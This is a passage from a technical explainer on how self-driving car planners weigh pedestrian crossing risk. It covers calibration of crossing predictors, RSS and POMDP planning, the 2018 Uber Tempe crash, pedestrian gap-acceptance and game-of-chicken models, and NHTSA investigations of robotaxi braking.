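At a probability of 0.1%, holding speed and braking hard each have an expected loss of about 1, while easing off has an expected loss of about 0.3. Easing off is the best response for probabilities between roughly 0.01% and 0.45%, and braking hard is best above that. Easing off for all 10,000 people with no cues would give a total loss of about 5,000, half that of braking hard for all of them.

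A small reduction in speed can shorten the stopping distance considerably while adding little travel time. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, slowing from 25 to 20 mph cuts the stopping distance by 30%, from 14.5 to 10.2 metres, and adds only 0.7 seconds to a 30-metre drive. Each further reduction of the same size saves less stopping distance and adds more time.

Easing off also postpones the decision. The car gets a new prediction a fraction of a second later and can speed up again if the person turns away. But pedestrians may take the slowing as an invitation to cross.

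### Whether a predicted 0.1% means 0.1%

A threshold is useful only if the probabilities are calibrated. To check them, testers sort predictions into bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of people who crossed. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |average prediction − observed share|

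Here *n_b* is the number of predictions in a bin and *n* is the total. Suppose 800 people have an average predicted crossing probability of 5%, but 10% of them cross, while another 200 have an average of 60%, but 50% of them cross. The ECE is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points. The maximum calibration error is the largest single gap, here 10 points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a crossing and 0 otherwise.

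None of these measures gives much weight to the errors that matter most for braking. If a predictor gives all 10,000 people a 0.05% probability of crossing when the true figure is 0.2%, its ECE is only 0.15 percentage points, but the car never brakes and the total penalty rises from 9,980 to 20,000. A predictor that gives 80% to people who cross 60% of the time is off by 20 points, but the car brakes for them either way.

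Small probabilities are also hard to check. Measuring a true crossing rate of 0.1% to within about a tenth of its value requires around 100 crossings, and so about 100,000 pedestrians whose predicted chance of crossing was 0.1%. The PIE dataset has fewer than 2,000 pedestrians in total.

PIE also has a much higher share of pedestrians who cross, about 28%, than an ordinary street, so its probabilities don't carry over directly. On a street where 0.2% of people cross in front of the car, the odds from a PIE-trained network should be divided by about 194. An output of 50% then means a risk of 0.5%, and the 0.1% threshold corresponds to an output of about 16%. This correction assumes that people who cross, and people who don't, look and move the same way in both places. That assumption is doubtful, because networks trained on PIE did poorly on JAAD.

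### Calibration tests on crossing and path predictions

Gesnouin and colleagues also measured calibration in their tests across datasets. When they averaged the predictions of each design's three versions, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 5 to 17 percentage points on PIE and from 3 to 24 on JAAD-all. Predictors with similar scores on other measures could differ widely in calibration. On JAAD-all, PCPA and ResNet-50, a simple single-image network, had almost the same AUC (0.64 and 0.63) and F1 (0.38 and 0.37), but their ECEs were 12 and 4 points. However, ResNet-50's largest gap in any bin was 44 points, compared with 28 for PCPA.

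Pretraining a network on a large set of sports videos improved its calibration on all three datasets. This is useful because companies can collect general video much more easily than video of crossings.

These ECEs measure confidence in whichever answer the network chose, "crossing" or "not crossing", which can hide a serious fault. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Acoustic Pedestrian Detection* (2026) gives an example from software that detects pedestrians by sound. By this usual measure, the software's calibration error was only about 7 to 8 percentage points, but when it reported a pedestrian, it was right only about 18% of the time. It was overconfident about "pedestrian" and underconfident about "no pedestrian", and these errors cancelled out within the bins. The calibration error was 32 to 37 points when measured on the probability of a pedestrian.

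Ashayer and colleagues report a similar contrast for their crossing model. When they measured confidence in the chosen answer, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 5 points on the first version of the PSI dataset and 4 on the second. For the probability of crossing, it was 36 and 31 points. The figure of 36 can't be right, because the square of the ECE can never exceed the Brier score, and 0.36² is 0.13, while the reported Brier score is 0.093. The software may have compared the crossing probability with the share of correct answers instead of the share of people who crossed. If so, the 31-point figure is unreliable too.

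The Brier scores don't have this problem. Temperature scaling improved the score from 0.214 to 0.188 on the second version of PSI but made no difference on the first. This method divides the network's raw score *z* by a constant *τ* before converting it into a probability. A *τ* above 1 makes the predictions less confident.

Using the same *τ* for every prediction is imprecise near the braking threshold. With *τ* at 1.1, a prediction of 90% becomes 88%, which hardly matters, but the probability for a raw score of −7 rises from 0.09% to 0.17%, crossing the 0.1% threshold. Developers choose *τ* to fit the whole set of predictions, most of which are nowhere near 0.1%, so the value that fits best overall may be wrong for the decision to brake.

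Path forecasts need calibration as well. If a forecaster gives an area of road a 90% chance of containing the pedestrian two seconds from now, the pedestrian should be there nine times out of ten. *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories* (2021) found that ordinary training produced overconfident forecasts, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.6%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 6.4%, and a training method that spreads the target over neighbouring positions reduced it further. Before correction, forecasts for 0.44 seconds ahead were less reliable than those for 2.52 seconds, which is a problem because a planner has the least time to correct mistakes about the next half-second.

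### Fixed limits on what people may do

Some planners avoid small probabilities altogether. They assume limits on how people can reasonably move, prepare for anything within those limits and ignore everything outside them. The best-known set of rules is responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. For a stationary obstacle, the car must keep a distance of at least

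d = vρ + ½αρ² + (v + αρ)²/(2β)

where *v* is the car's speed, *ρ* its response time, *α* the most it might accelerate during that time and *β* the braking it can count on afterwards. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 7 m/s², the distance at 25 mph is 16.4 metres. If the car can count on braking of only 4 m/s², it is 24.4 metres.

The pedestrian gets a similar margin. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that someone standing on a residential street needs half a second to respond and can speed up or slow down at 2 m/s². By the formula, that person could move 50 centimetres before stopping, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. For someone running at 10 km/h, the formula gives about 5 metres. (The paper gives roughly 15, which doesn't follow from its stated values.)

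RSS then applies right of way. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must be ready to yield. Beside a fast road with a pavement, the car may assume that people won't suddenly run out. It may assume the same of a pedestrian waiting at a red light at a crossing. If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, the car must brake, but if it can no longer stop in time and hits them, it is "not responsible".

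The cost threshold can lead to a different decision than RSS. If one in 500 people at that red light walks out anyway, the risk is 0.2%, and a car with a threshold of 0.1% should slow down. RSS would let it continue at normal speed. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) objects more generally that RSS is designed mainly to rule out responsibility for a crash, not to show that the remaining risk is reasonable. The objection is strong for pedestrians, because a person who breaks the rules is as easily hurt as one who follows them.

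Stricter limits make the car overcautious. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car that assumed the vehicle ahead could stop instantly would have to treat all traffic as stationary. They want regulators to set the limits. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the limits as a balance between safety and usefulness that developers can adjust to local expectations.

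*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) suggests making the RSS rules less conservative by considering intentions and letting the car swerve as well as brake. RSS is still used to assess safety. For example, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) builds on it to judge when a situation is dangerous.

In April 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846. It lists common situations and the quantities that a safety model must limit in each. When a pedestrian is crossing the car's path, these include the pedestrian's speed, how fast they can change direction and how long they take to respond. Unlike the RSS example, this situation explicitly includes people who cross against a red signal.

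The limits have to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE (2022) defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition allows a wide range of limits. The working group's review of earlier studies found average speeds of about 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk without signals, a maximum of 4.6 m/s among jaywalkers in one study and a maximum of 12.4 m/s in another, which is about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. At these speeds, someone 5 metres from the car's path would reach it in 3.3, 1.1 or 0.4 seconds. A planner that allowed for the highest speed would have to drive very slowly past every pedestrian.

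IEEE has since added guidance on choosing and checking the values (IEEE 3321-2024) and completed an amendment to the standard in 2025. But according to *WG*, the working group's page, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction. A car could therefore stay within every limit for pedestrians and still hit a person its software had labelled a signpost.

### Planning over hidden intentions

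Another kind of planner treats the pedestrian's intention as a hidden fact to infer while driving, using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It keeps a probability for each possible intention and updates these probabilities, together called its belief, with every observation. It then searches through sequences of its own actions and possible observations, chooses the actions with the best expected result, and carries out only the first one before planning again.

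Luo, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *PORCA*, built such a planner for a robot scooter and drove it through a crowd on a Singapore university plaza, with nearly one person per square metre. The planner treated each person's destination as the hidden intention and recalculated the scooter's steering and speed three times a second. Its caution came mainly from a collision penalty of 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where *v* is the scooter's speed. The penalty is 1,500 at 1 m/s and 16,500 at 4 m/s, so slowing down is worthwhile even when it can't rule out a collision.

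A POMDP planner can also calculate when it is worth waiting for more information. Suppose a pedestrian has a 1% chance of crossing, and 60% of people who are about to cross will lean forward in the next half-second, compared with 3% of those who aren't. If the person leans forward, the probability of crossing rises to 0.6 × 0.01 / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99), or 17%. If they don't, it falls to 0.4%. Easing off for that half-second delays the car only slightly and leaves it better placed for either result. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, identifies this kind of information gathering as a demonstrated strength of POMDPs.

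The main practical difficulty is the amount of computation. If each of ten pedestrians has four possible destinations, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Giving the planner more options adds to the search but can be worthwhile. *Intention-Aware Navigation in Crowds with Extended-Space POMDP Planning* (2022) found that a vehicle got through crowds faster when the planner controlled its speed and direction together than when it controlled only speed along a fixed path.

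Many planners save time by examining only a random sample of possible futures, so they can miss rare dangers. If a pedestrian has a 0.1% chance of stepping into the road and the planner samples 500 futures, there is a 61% chance that the pedestrian stays out of the road in all of them. Developers can sample dangerous futures more often and correct for this by giving those samples less weight, but they have to know which futures are dangerous.

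The belief can also be wrong if the assumptions behind it are wrong. An intention that isn't on the planner's list has a probability of zero, whatever the person does. Luo and colleagues' model gives pedestrians more of the responsibility for avoiding a collision when they are close to the vehicle, which is too optimistic for someone who hasn't noticed the vehicle.

### Keeping a stop available

A contingency planner prepares several plans that begin the same way. In one, the car might continue past the pedestrian, and in another it might stop. The car follows their shared beginning until it has to choose. Before that point, it doesn't need to brake for a person who may never step out, but it must remain able to stop.

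The earlier stopping calculation showed that a car travelling at 35 mph can neither stop in time nor get past first if the pedestrian steps out when the car is 22 to 25 metres away. A contingency planner would reject a plan that held 35 mph through that stretch. The car can slow to 29 mph beforehand, without stopping, and it then has a safe response wherever it is when the person steps out, according to the formula used for hidden pedestrians.

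The result depends on which possibilities the planner includes. If the person might run at 3 m/s, the limit falls from 29 mph to 5 mph. Ignoring unlikely possibilities keeps the car moving, but then the planner again needs a threshold and calibrated probabilities. It must also allow enough time to determine which plan is needed. A plan that assumes the car will recognise the person's first step immediately fails if the perception software takes another half-second, because at 35 mph the car travels nearly 8 metres in that time.

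### Copying human drivers

An end-to-end network that learns by imitation has no explicit *F* or *M*. Its caution comes from how the recorded drivers behaved and from how training scores its errors. An advantage is that it can learn from good drivers to ease off by varying amounts in situations that no engineer has described.

But ordinary recordings rarely show when a driver was too bold. In the example with 10,000 people at the kerb, a driver who never slowed in advance would produce 9,980 recordings that looked faultless, and the network would learn from all of them that holding speed was right. Training also usually measures how far the network's path is from the driver's, so driving half a metre too far counts as the same error on an empty road as in front of a child.

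The caution of such a network is also harder to adjust. In a planner with explicit costs, an engineer can change *M* and calculate the new threshold. In a network, the engineer has to change the training examples or the scoring, which can also affect how the car drives in other situations. When Ma and colleagues retrained a planner on hidden hazards, for example, it also drove more slowly where there was no hazard.

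Developers can add penalties for simulated collisions or have separate software check each path, as Waymo does. With either addition, they must again choose explicitly how to weigh different outcomes and what to assume people might do. A check strict enough to catch the network's mistakes will also interrupt it when it is driving well.

### How Uber's software handled the pedestrian in Tempe

The NTSB's record of the 2018 crash shows how several such choices can combine. The table lists the labels the software gave the woman as she crossed from the left with her bicycle.

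| Time before impact | Software's label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
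| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | The pause ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

Between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s would have moved 3.6 metres across the road. Each time the pedestrian's label changed, the software discarded their earlier positions and so missed this movement.

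The software also assigned goals to objects based on their labels. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict that they would cross if it tracked their movement continuously under the label "pedestrian". It never gave the woman that label. Uber could have anticipated the situation, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks.

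The emergency braking rules were written with a strong emphasis on avoiding false alarms. When preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second, the car waited one second before emergency braking. If the hazard was still there, the car braked hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. If hard braking could only make the impact less severe, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently instead.

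Removing the pause alone would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. When the software recognised the danger, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph, and its rules required it to build up braking force slowly. If it had braked at once with the quicker build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. These estimates assume that she was in the same place when the car arrived, although even a short delay might have let her get clear. The larger failure was that the software took more than four seconds to recognise that she was crossing.

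Uber relied on the human operator to intervene when the software failed, which lowers *M*. If an operator prevents 99% of the harm from the software's misses, *M* falls from 1,000 to 10 and the threshold for braking rises to 9%. But this operator spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. Even if she had prevented all the harm from misses while looking up, *M* would have been 340 and the threshold about 0.3%, so braking only above 9% would have been dangerous.

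Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

After the crash, Uber removed the pause, kept Volvo's system on and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking couldn't prevent a collision. It also added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

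Uber reported that false alarms did not increase after it removed the pause. This suggests the pause may have been unnecessary, but the new tests took place at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 45 mph, the car has to react to people much farther away, where its predictions are less certain, so it could have had more false alarms.

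## How pedestrians and cars respond to each other at a crosswalk

Pedestrians at the kerb use an approaching car's speed to predict whether it will stop, so a self-driving car's speed changes the behaviour that its own software has to forecast. At a crosswalk without signals, there are a few seconds to settle who goes first, and this usually happens without any gesture.

### Choosing a gap

Traffic researchers use the term "gap acceptance" for a pedestrian's choice of whether to cross in front of an approaching car. In the simplest model, the pedestrian compares the time until the car arrives with the time they need to cross. At 1.4 m/s, crossing a 3.5-metre lane takes 2.5 seconds, so a pedestrian who starts when the car is 5 seconds away has 2.5 seconds to spare. *Analysis of Pedestrian Street-Crossing Decision-Making Based on Vehicle Deceleration-Safety Gap* proposes instead that people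 judge how hard the car would have to brake. A car travelling at 25 mph must brake at about 1.6 m/s² to stop before a crosswalk 40 metres away, and at about 3.1 m/s² if the crosswalk is 20 metres away.

Most gap models only give the chance that someone accepts a gap. They don't predict when the person sets off, or how they respond to a car that is slowing down. Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, dealt with both using an evidence-accumulation model, a type that psychologists developed for simple laboratory choices. Noisy evidence in favour of crossing builds up in the pedestrian's mind, and they set off when it reaches a threshold. If *A* is the accumulated evidence,

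dA/dt = s − αA + noise

where *s* is the evidence at that moment and *α* is the rate at which old evidence fades. The momentary evidence depends on an adjusted arrival time, *T*:

s = arctan[0.59 × (T − 1.64)]

T = τ + 0.75(D/v′ − τ) + 0.59(τ̇ + 1)

Here *D* is the car's distance, *τ* is its arrival time at its current speed, and *τ̇* is the rate at which *τ* changes. *v′* is the speed pedestrians supposedly expect, set at 50 km/h. Evidence counts towards crossing when *T* is above 1.64 seconds and against it when *T* is lower. The other numbers come from fitting the model to people's choices.

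When two cars would arrive at the same time, people in the experiment crossed earlier in front of the faster one, which is dangerous because it would need more room to stop and would hit them harder. The middle term of *T* accounts for this habit. A car 64 metres away at 50 km/h and a car 32 metres away at 25 km/h will both arrive in 4.6 seconds, but *T* is 4.6 seconds for the faster car and only 2.9 seconds for the slower one, so the model also predicts earlier crossings in front of the faster car.

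Twenty people wearing virtual-reality headsets pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. The model's average crossing times were off by 0.22 seconds when the car held its speed and 0.47 seconds when it yielded. Pekkanen and colleagues then applied the model to 40 other people, who walked across a projected street between two cars. They refitted one of the model's values, added another for a headlight signal and kept the rest. The average error was 0.38 seconds.

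This is good evidence that the model captures something general, but the model is not accurate enough to control a car. It uses the same values for everyone, and it predicts some crossings in gaps so short that almost nobody took them. The participants also knew that no car could hurt them.

Later work supports the basic mechanism. *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration* tested many model variants against 7,200 simulator trials by 60 people. Pedestrians tended to cross either early or once a yielding car had nearly stopped. Only variants that included both evidence accumulation and imperfect perception reproduced this pattern. The crossing predictor in Azarmi's thesis draws on the same type of model.

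People's movements are harder to predict once they are in the road. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (Al-Haideri and Farooq, 2026) studied 137 pedestrians who crossed in front of the recording cars in the nuScenes dataset. Its model predicted whether each person would speed up or slow down from one second to the next. It was right 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

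### How braking shows that a car will stop

A yielding car can seem threatening for most of its approach. In one scenario from the headset experiment, a car 64 metres away at 50 km/h brakes evenly and stops 4 metres short of the pedestrian 8.6 seconds later. For the first 6.4 seconds, the car's distance shrinks proportionally faster than its speed, so the time it would take to reach the pedestrian at its current speed falls from 4.6 to 2.2 seconds. Only then does that time start to rise. A pedestrian who didn't cross at the start therefore has even less reason to do so over the next several seconds, although the car is yielding throughout.

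For a car that brakes evenly and stops *d* metres short, the arrival time starts to rise when the car is 2*d* metres away. If the car in this scenario stopped 8 metres short instead of 4, its arrival time would start to rise 1.4 seconds sooner and would never fall below 3.0 seconds, yet it would need to brake only slightly harder, at 1.7 m/s² instead of 1.6. Aiming to stop a little early is therefore an easy way for a car to show that it is yielding.

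Participants crossed sooner when the car stopped further away. They also crossed sooner than the change in arrival time alone would predict, which suggests they recognised the braking itself as a sign that the car would stop.

Developers have also tried displays on the outside of the car, such as lights and symbols. According to Madigan, Lee and colleagues, earlier studies found that these can make people cross earlier and more often. In Pekkanen and colleagues' second experiment, three quick headlight flashes had about the same effect as an extra 0.94 seconds before the car arrived, although nobody had told the participants what the flashes meant. A slowly pulsing light band had a considerably smaller effect. British drivers commonly flash their headlights to give way, so the result may not hold in countries where a flash is a warning.

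### Why a slow approach can stall both sides

When a car slows without stopping, the pedestrian can't tell whether it is giving way. A car 6 metres away and creeping forward at 2 m/s will arrive in 3 seconds, which is long enough to cross one lane. In the fitted model, however, *T* is only about 1.1 seconds, so evidence builds up against crossing. This result is an extrapolation, because the experiment didn't include cars holding such a low speed. Waiting is also sensible because the car could speed up.

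Meanwhile, the planner receives a track of someone who is still at the kerb and facing the road. Its estimate of the crossing probability hardly changes, so the car keeps creeping. If the car and the pedestrian each independently have a 90% chance of holding back in any given second, both hold back 81% of the time, and the standoff lasts more than five seconds on average. About one in 19 such standoffs ends with both setting off at once.

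A car can usually resolve the ambiguity by stopping completely, since its arrival time becomes infinite, but stopping for everyone near a crosswalk would be overcautious.

### The freezing robot problem

When enough people make a scene too complex, a cautious planner may rate every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

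Suppose pedestrians reach a crosswalk at random times and never give way, and a car needs a 5-second gap to get through. If one person arrives every 3 seconds on average, the car waits about 8 seconds. If one arrives every second, it waits 2 minutes and 22 seconds.

More accurate forecasts of each person's path wouldn't help, because the crosswalk would still be full. Trautman and Krause found that uncertainty in the predictions contributed little to the problem. The problem arises because the planner doesn't account for people adjusting to the robot. If a third of the pedestrians in the example paused to let the car through, the average wait at the busier crosswalk would fall to 36 seconds.

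The remedy is to predict everyone's movements jointly, including the robot's own. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, developed a method of this kind and tested robot navigation in 488 runs through dense crowds. In simplified form,

P(all paths) ∝ ψ(all paths) × P(path 1) × P(path 2) × …

The separate probabilities describe where each person would go if alone. The factor *ψ* is close to zero for any combination of paths in which two nearly collide, so the most probable combinations are those in which everyone shifts a little. The robot follows its own path from one of these combinations.

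The danger is that a particular pedestrian may not give way. If 99% of pedestrians would, the 1% chance that this one won't is still ten times the 0.1% braking threshold in the earlier example. A car can choose its speed expecting the pedestrian to give way, but it must still be able to stop if they keep walking.

A pedestrian who is waiting to see whether a car will stop can look like one who is giving way. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes how the journalist Geoffrey Fowler stepped onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and waited to see whether a Waymo car would stop, but it drove past. Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross.

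### Crossing as a game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) points out that nobody can opt out once challenged, because refusing to play counts as swerving. A player's reputation therefore matters a lot.

The table applies the game to a crosswalk. It uses invented numbers for the seconds each side loses, with a collision counted as 1,000 seconds for each.

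| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | Each loses 3 | Pedestrian loses 5, car loses 0 |
| Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian loses 0, car loses 5 | Each loses 1,000 |

If *p* is the chance that the car keeps going, the pedestrian loses an average of 3 + 2*p* seconds by waiting and 1,000*p* seconds by crossing. Crossing is better only if *p* is below 3/998, or about 0.3%. If a collision counts as a million seconds, the limit falls to about 0.0003%, and even a tiny chance that the driver is drunk or looking at a phone is enough to keep people on the kerb. If the car is certain to stop, the pedestrian loses no time by crossing.

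*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) predicts that driverless cars would become slow in dense city centres and that some trips would shift to walking and cycling. Pedestrians usually yield to human drivers, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose. Driverless cars would be sober, attentive and law-abiding, so people could cross whenever a car had room to brake. Pedestrians would even have an incentive to act unpredictably, since stepping into the street might be enough to slow the car. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane for the same reason.

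Millard-Ball doesn't see this as only a problem. Cities could respond with fences and stricter jaywalking enforcement, or create more streets designed for pedestrians.

The argument depends on the car being able to stop in time. A car doing 25 mph needs 14.5 metres to stop, so it can't stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead. People must also be able to tell which cars are driverless, as The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes. That is easier with today's robotaxis, which often have conspicuous sensors on the roof, but most of the cars around them still have human drivers. A pedestrian who gets used to stepping out in front of robotaxis may mistakenly step out in front of a car with a human driver.

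Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, turned the single choice into a series. In this version, called sequential chicken, the car and the pedestrian approach the same point along rows of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time to move one square (slow) or two (fast). If *y* and *x* are the numbers of squares they have left, the value of the current position is the value of a small game whose four outcomes are the next positions:

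| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | V(y−1, x−1) | V(y−1, x−2) |
| Car fast | V(y−2, x−1) | V(y−2, x−2) |

We can find the best strategy at every distance by working backwards from the possible outcomes, a crash or a safe passage. Under this strategy, the pedestrian and the car each yield with a small probability at first, and that probability rises towards one half as they get closer. Once only one of them slows, the contest ends and the other passes first.

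In this model, a car that always yields loses every time, so to make progress it must keep a very small chance of not yielding, and therefore of a collision. That would be hard to defend on a public road, particularly at a crosswalk where the pedestrian has priority. Camara and Fox (2020) add the condition that the car signals only through its position. It may not need to threaten a collision if it can discourage people in other ways, such as by coming uncomfortably close at low speed, but many pedestrians would object to that too.

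### How people behave around real driverless cars

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested the sequential game with a real vehicle. Each of 27 people crossed its path 20 times while its software used the model to choose between a slow and a fast speed. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and participants had to take tiny steps that slowed them to a similar degree. A person on board could cut the power.

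The chance that a pedestrian had yielded rose as the pedestrian and vehicle got closer, much as the model predicted. Pedestrians won 57% of the contests, but this is a poor measure of how assertive they were, because the experimenter kept adjusting the vehicle's starting point to make the contests close. In the best fit, a "crash" was only as bad as losing 3 seconds. That figure can't represent the fear of being hit by a car at normal speed, and it may partly reflect the discomfort of a near miss. The participants in three emergency stops said that they had deliberately tested the safety operator and would have been less aggressive without one. This is a tiny sample, but it is consistent with the claim that people are more assertive when they know that something will stop the vehicle.

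*The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 people on a public road in China where commercial robotaxis operate. They crossed repeatedly for 20 minutes at a zebra crossing without a traffic light, and their trust in driverless cars rose. Trust was also higher among people who reported more crossing errors, such as not checking the traffic, and among those less inclined to yield to vehicles. Millard-Ball's argument implies that such people would take advantage of a cautious car. But the study measured trust rather than the gaps in traffic people accepted, and the researchers had told participants to cross as often as possible.

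*Comparative Conflict Analysis between Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles with Pedestrians* (Avignone, Bassani and colleagues, 2025) compares 33 pedestrian encounters with driverless shuttles and 135 with human drivers, all filmed at a crosswalk in an Italian city. The people filmed were not taking part in an experiment. The shuttles always yielded, while the human drivers failed to yield 20% of the time. Pedestrians stopped for more than a second in 12% of the encounters with shuttles and 24% of those with human drivers. This suggests that predictable yielding makes pedestrians more confident, but 12% of 33 is only four encounters, so the difference could be due to chance. The shuttles also waited until the crosswalk was completely clear, which can hold up traffic.

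Surveys and simulator experiments give mixed results on whether pedestrians take more risks around driverless cars. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey of 493 people, who said they would be more willing to make a risky crossing in front of a driverless car than in front of a human driver. In a French virtual-reality experiment, 60 participants hesitated longer in front of driverless cars, but they accepted shorter gaps when a driverless car gave way in the near lane and a conventional car was approaching in the far lane. A car that yields clearly could therefore lead a pedestrian into the path of another car.

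The best evidence of a change in behaviour comes from drivers. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared 706 cases in Waymo's recordings where a driver cut in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 where a driver cut in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.6 metres in front of human drivers. Among cars travelling at similar speeds, the difference was still 1.7 metres. However, gaps under 5 metres were less common in front of the Waymo car (9% compared with 14%).

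Drivers may have been exploiting the car's caution, or they may have trusted it to brake reliably. Neither explanation necessarily applies to pedestrians, who risk much more. Millard-Ball's prediction is plausible, but these studies don't show that people now cross at will in front of robotaxis. Researchers could test it by comparing the gaps that pedestrians accept in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same crosswalk. Chang and colleagues filmed their crossing with a drone, so they may already have suitable recordings.

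### What recordings of human drivers leave out

A predictor trained on recordings of pedestrians near human drivers learns how people behave when a car might not stop. In Toronto's PIE recordings, for example, a pedestrian may have waited because they didn't trust the driver to stop. The same person might step out in front of a car they expect to yield.

Suppose 2% of people at the kerb step out in front of human drivers and 6% step out in front of a robotaxi. A predictor calibrated on encounters with human drivers would underestimate the odds of someone stepping out in front of a robotaxi by a factor of about three. Someone with a predicted risk of 0.05% would have a true risk of about 0.16%, so the car would hold its speed even though the true risk was above the example braking threshold of 0.1%.

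Recordings from a company's own robotaxis are better, but they also go out of date because people's trust can grow with experience and the company can change how its cars drive. For instance, eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that Waymo has been making its cars more assertive. Pedestrians who learned to rely on the earlier style might keep stepping out for a while, so developers would need to recheck calibration after each such change.

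Inconsistent behaviour between driverless and human-driven cars could lead to more crashes while both share the road during the transition, according to simulations described in an article in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

Developers can test a new driving style in simulation first, using pedestrians that react to the car. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) is one attempt to build them. But a simulated pedestrian fitted to data on how people cross in front of human drivers would be too hesitant around a car that people expect to stop, and the planner would again be unprepared for people who step out in front of it.

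## Overcaution and undercaution on public roads

Robotaxis on public roads have been both too cautious and not cautious enough. By October 2023, NHTSA was questioning Cruise, then owned by General Motors, about hard braking that had led to collisions. Insurance Journal's *US Probes GM's Cruise Robocars Over Pedestrian Close Calls* (2023) reports that the agency also wrote to Cruise that month about cars that appeared not to yield to pedestrians in crosswalks.

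NHTSA has since closed both Cruise investigations and one into hard braking by vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The figures below come from NHTSA's closing documents: *PE22014 Close Resume* (2024), *PE24015 Close Resume* (2025) and *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025).

| | Cruise: hard braking | Zoox: hard braking | Cruise: too little caution near pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | December 2022 | May 2024 | October 2023 |
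| Closed | August 2024 | March 2025 | January 2025 |
| Events reviewed | 7,632 hard-braking events | Number not given | 1,113 conflicts with pedestrians |
| Collisions | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Collisions with injuries | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Vehicles recalled | 1,194 | 258 | 950 |

### Braking that leads to rear-end crashes

The first Cruise investigation began with three rear-end collisions. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), the car had braked hard in each one because another road user was approaching quickly from behind. The software could wrongly predict the path of someone following closely, or the car's sensors could lose precision at very short range. The software could also react to a supposed danger ahead that was unrelated to the follower.

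NHTSA selected the 7,632 braking events mainly by how sharply the car slowed, without judging whether the braking was appropriate. The events therefore can't be used to calculate how often Cruise's cars braked unnecessarily, but they do give a rough idea of how dangerous hard braking is. There was one collision for every 763 events and one injury collision for every 1,908. All four injury collisions involved a vulnerable road user.

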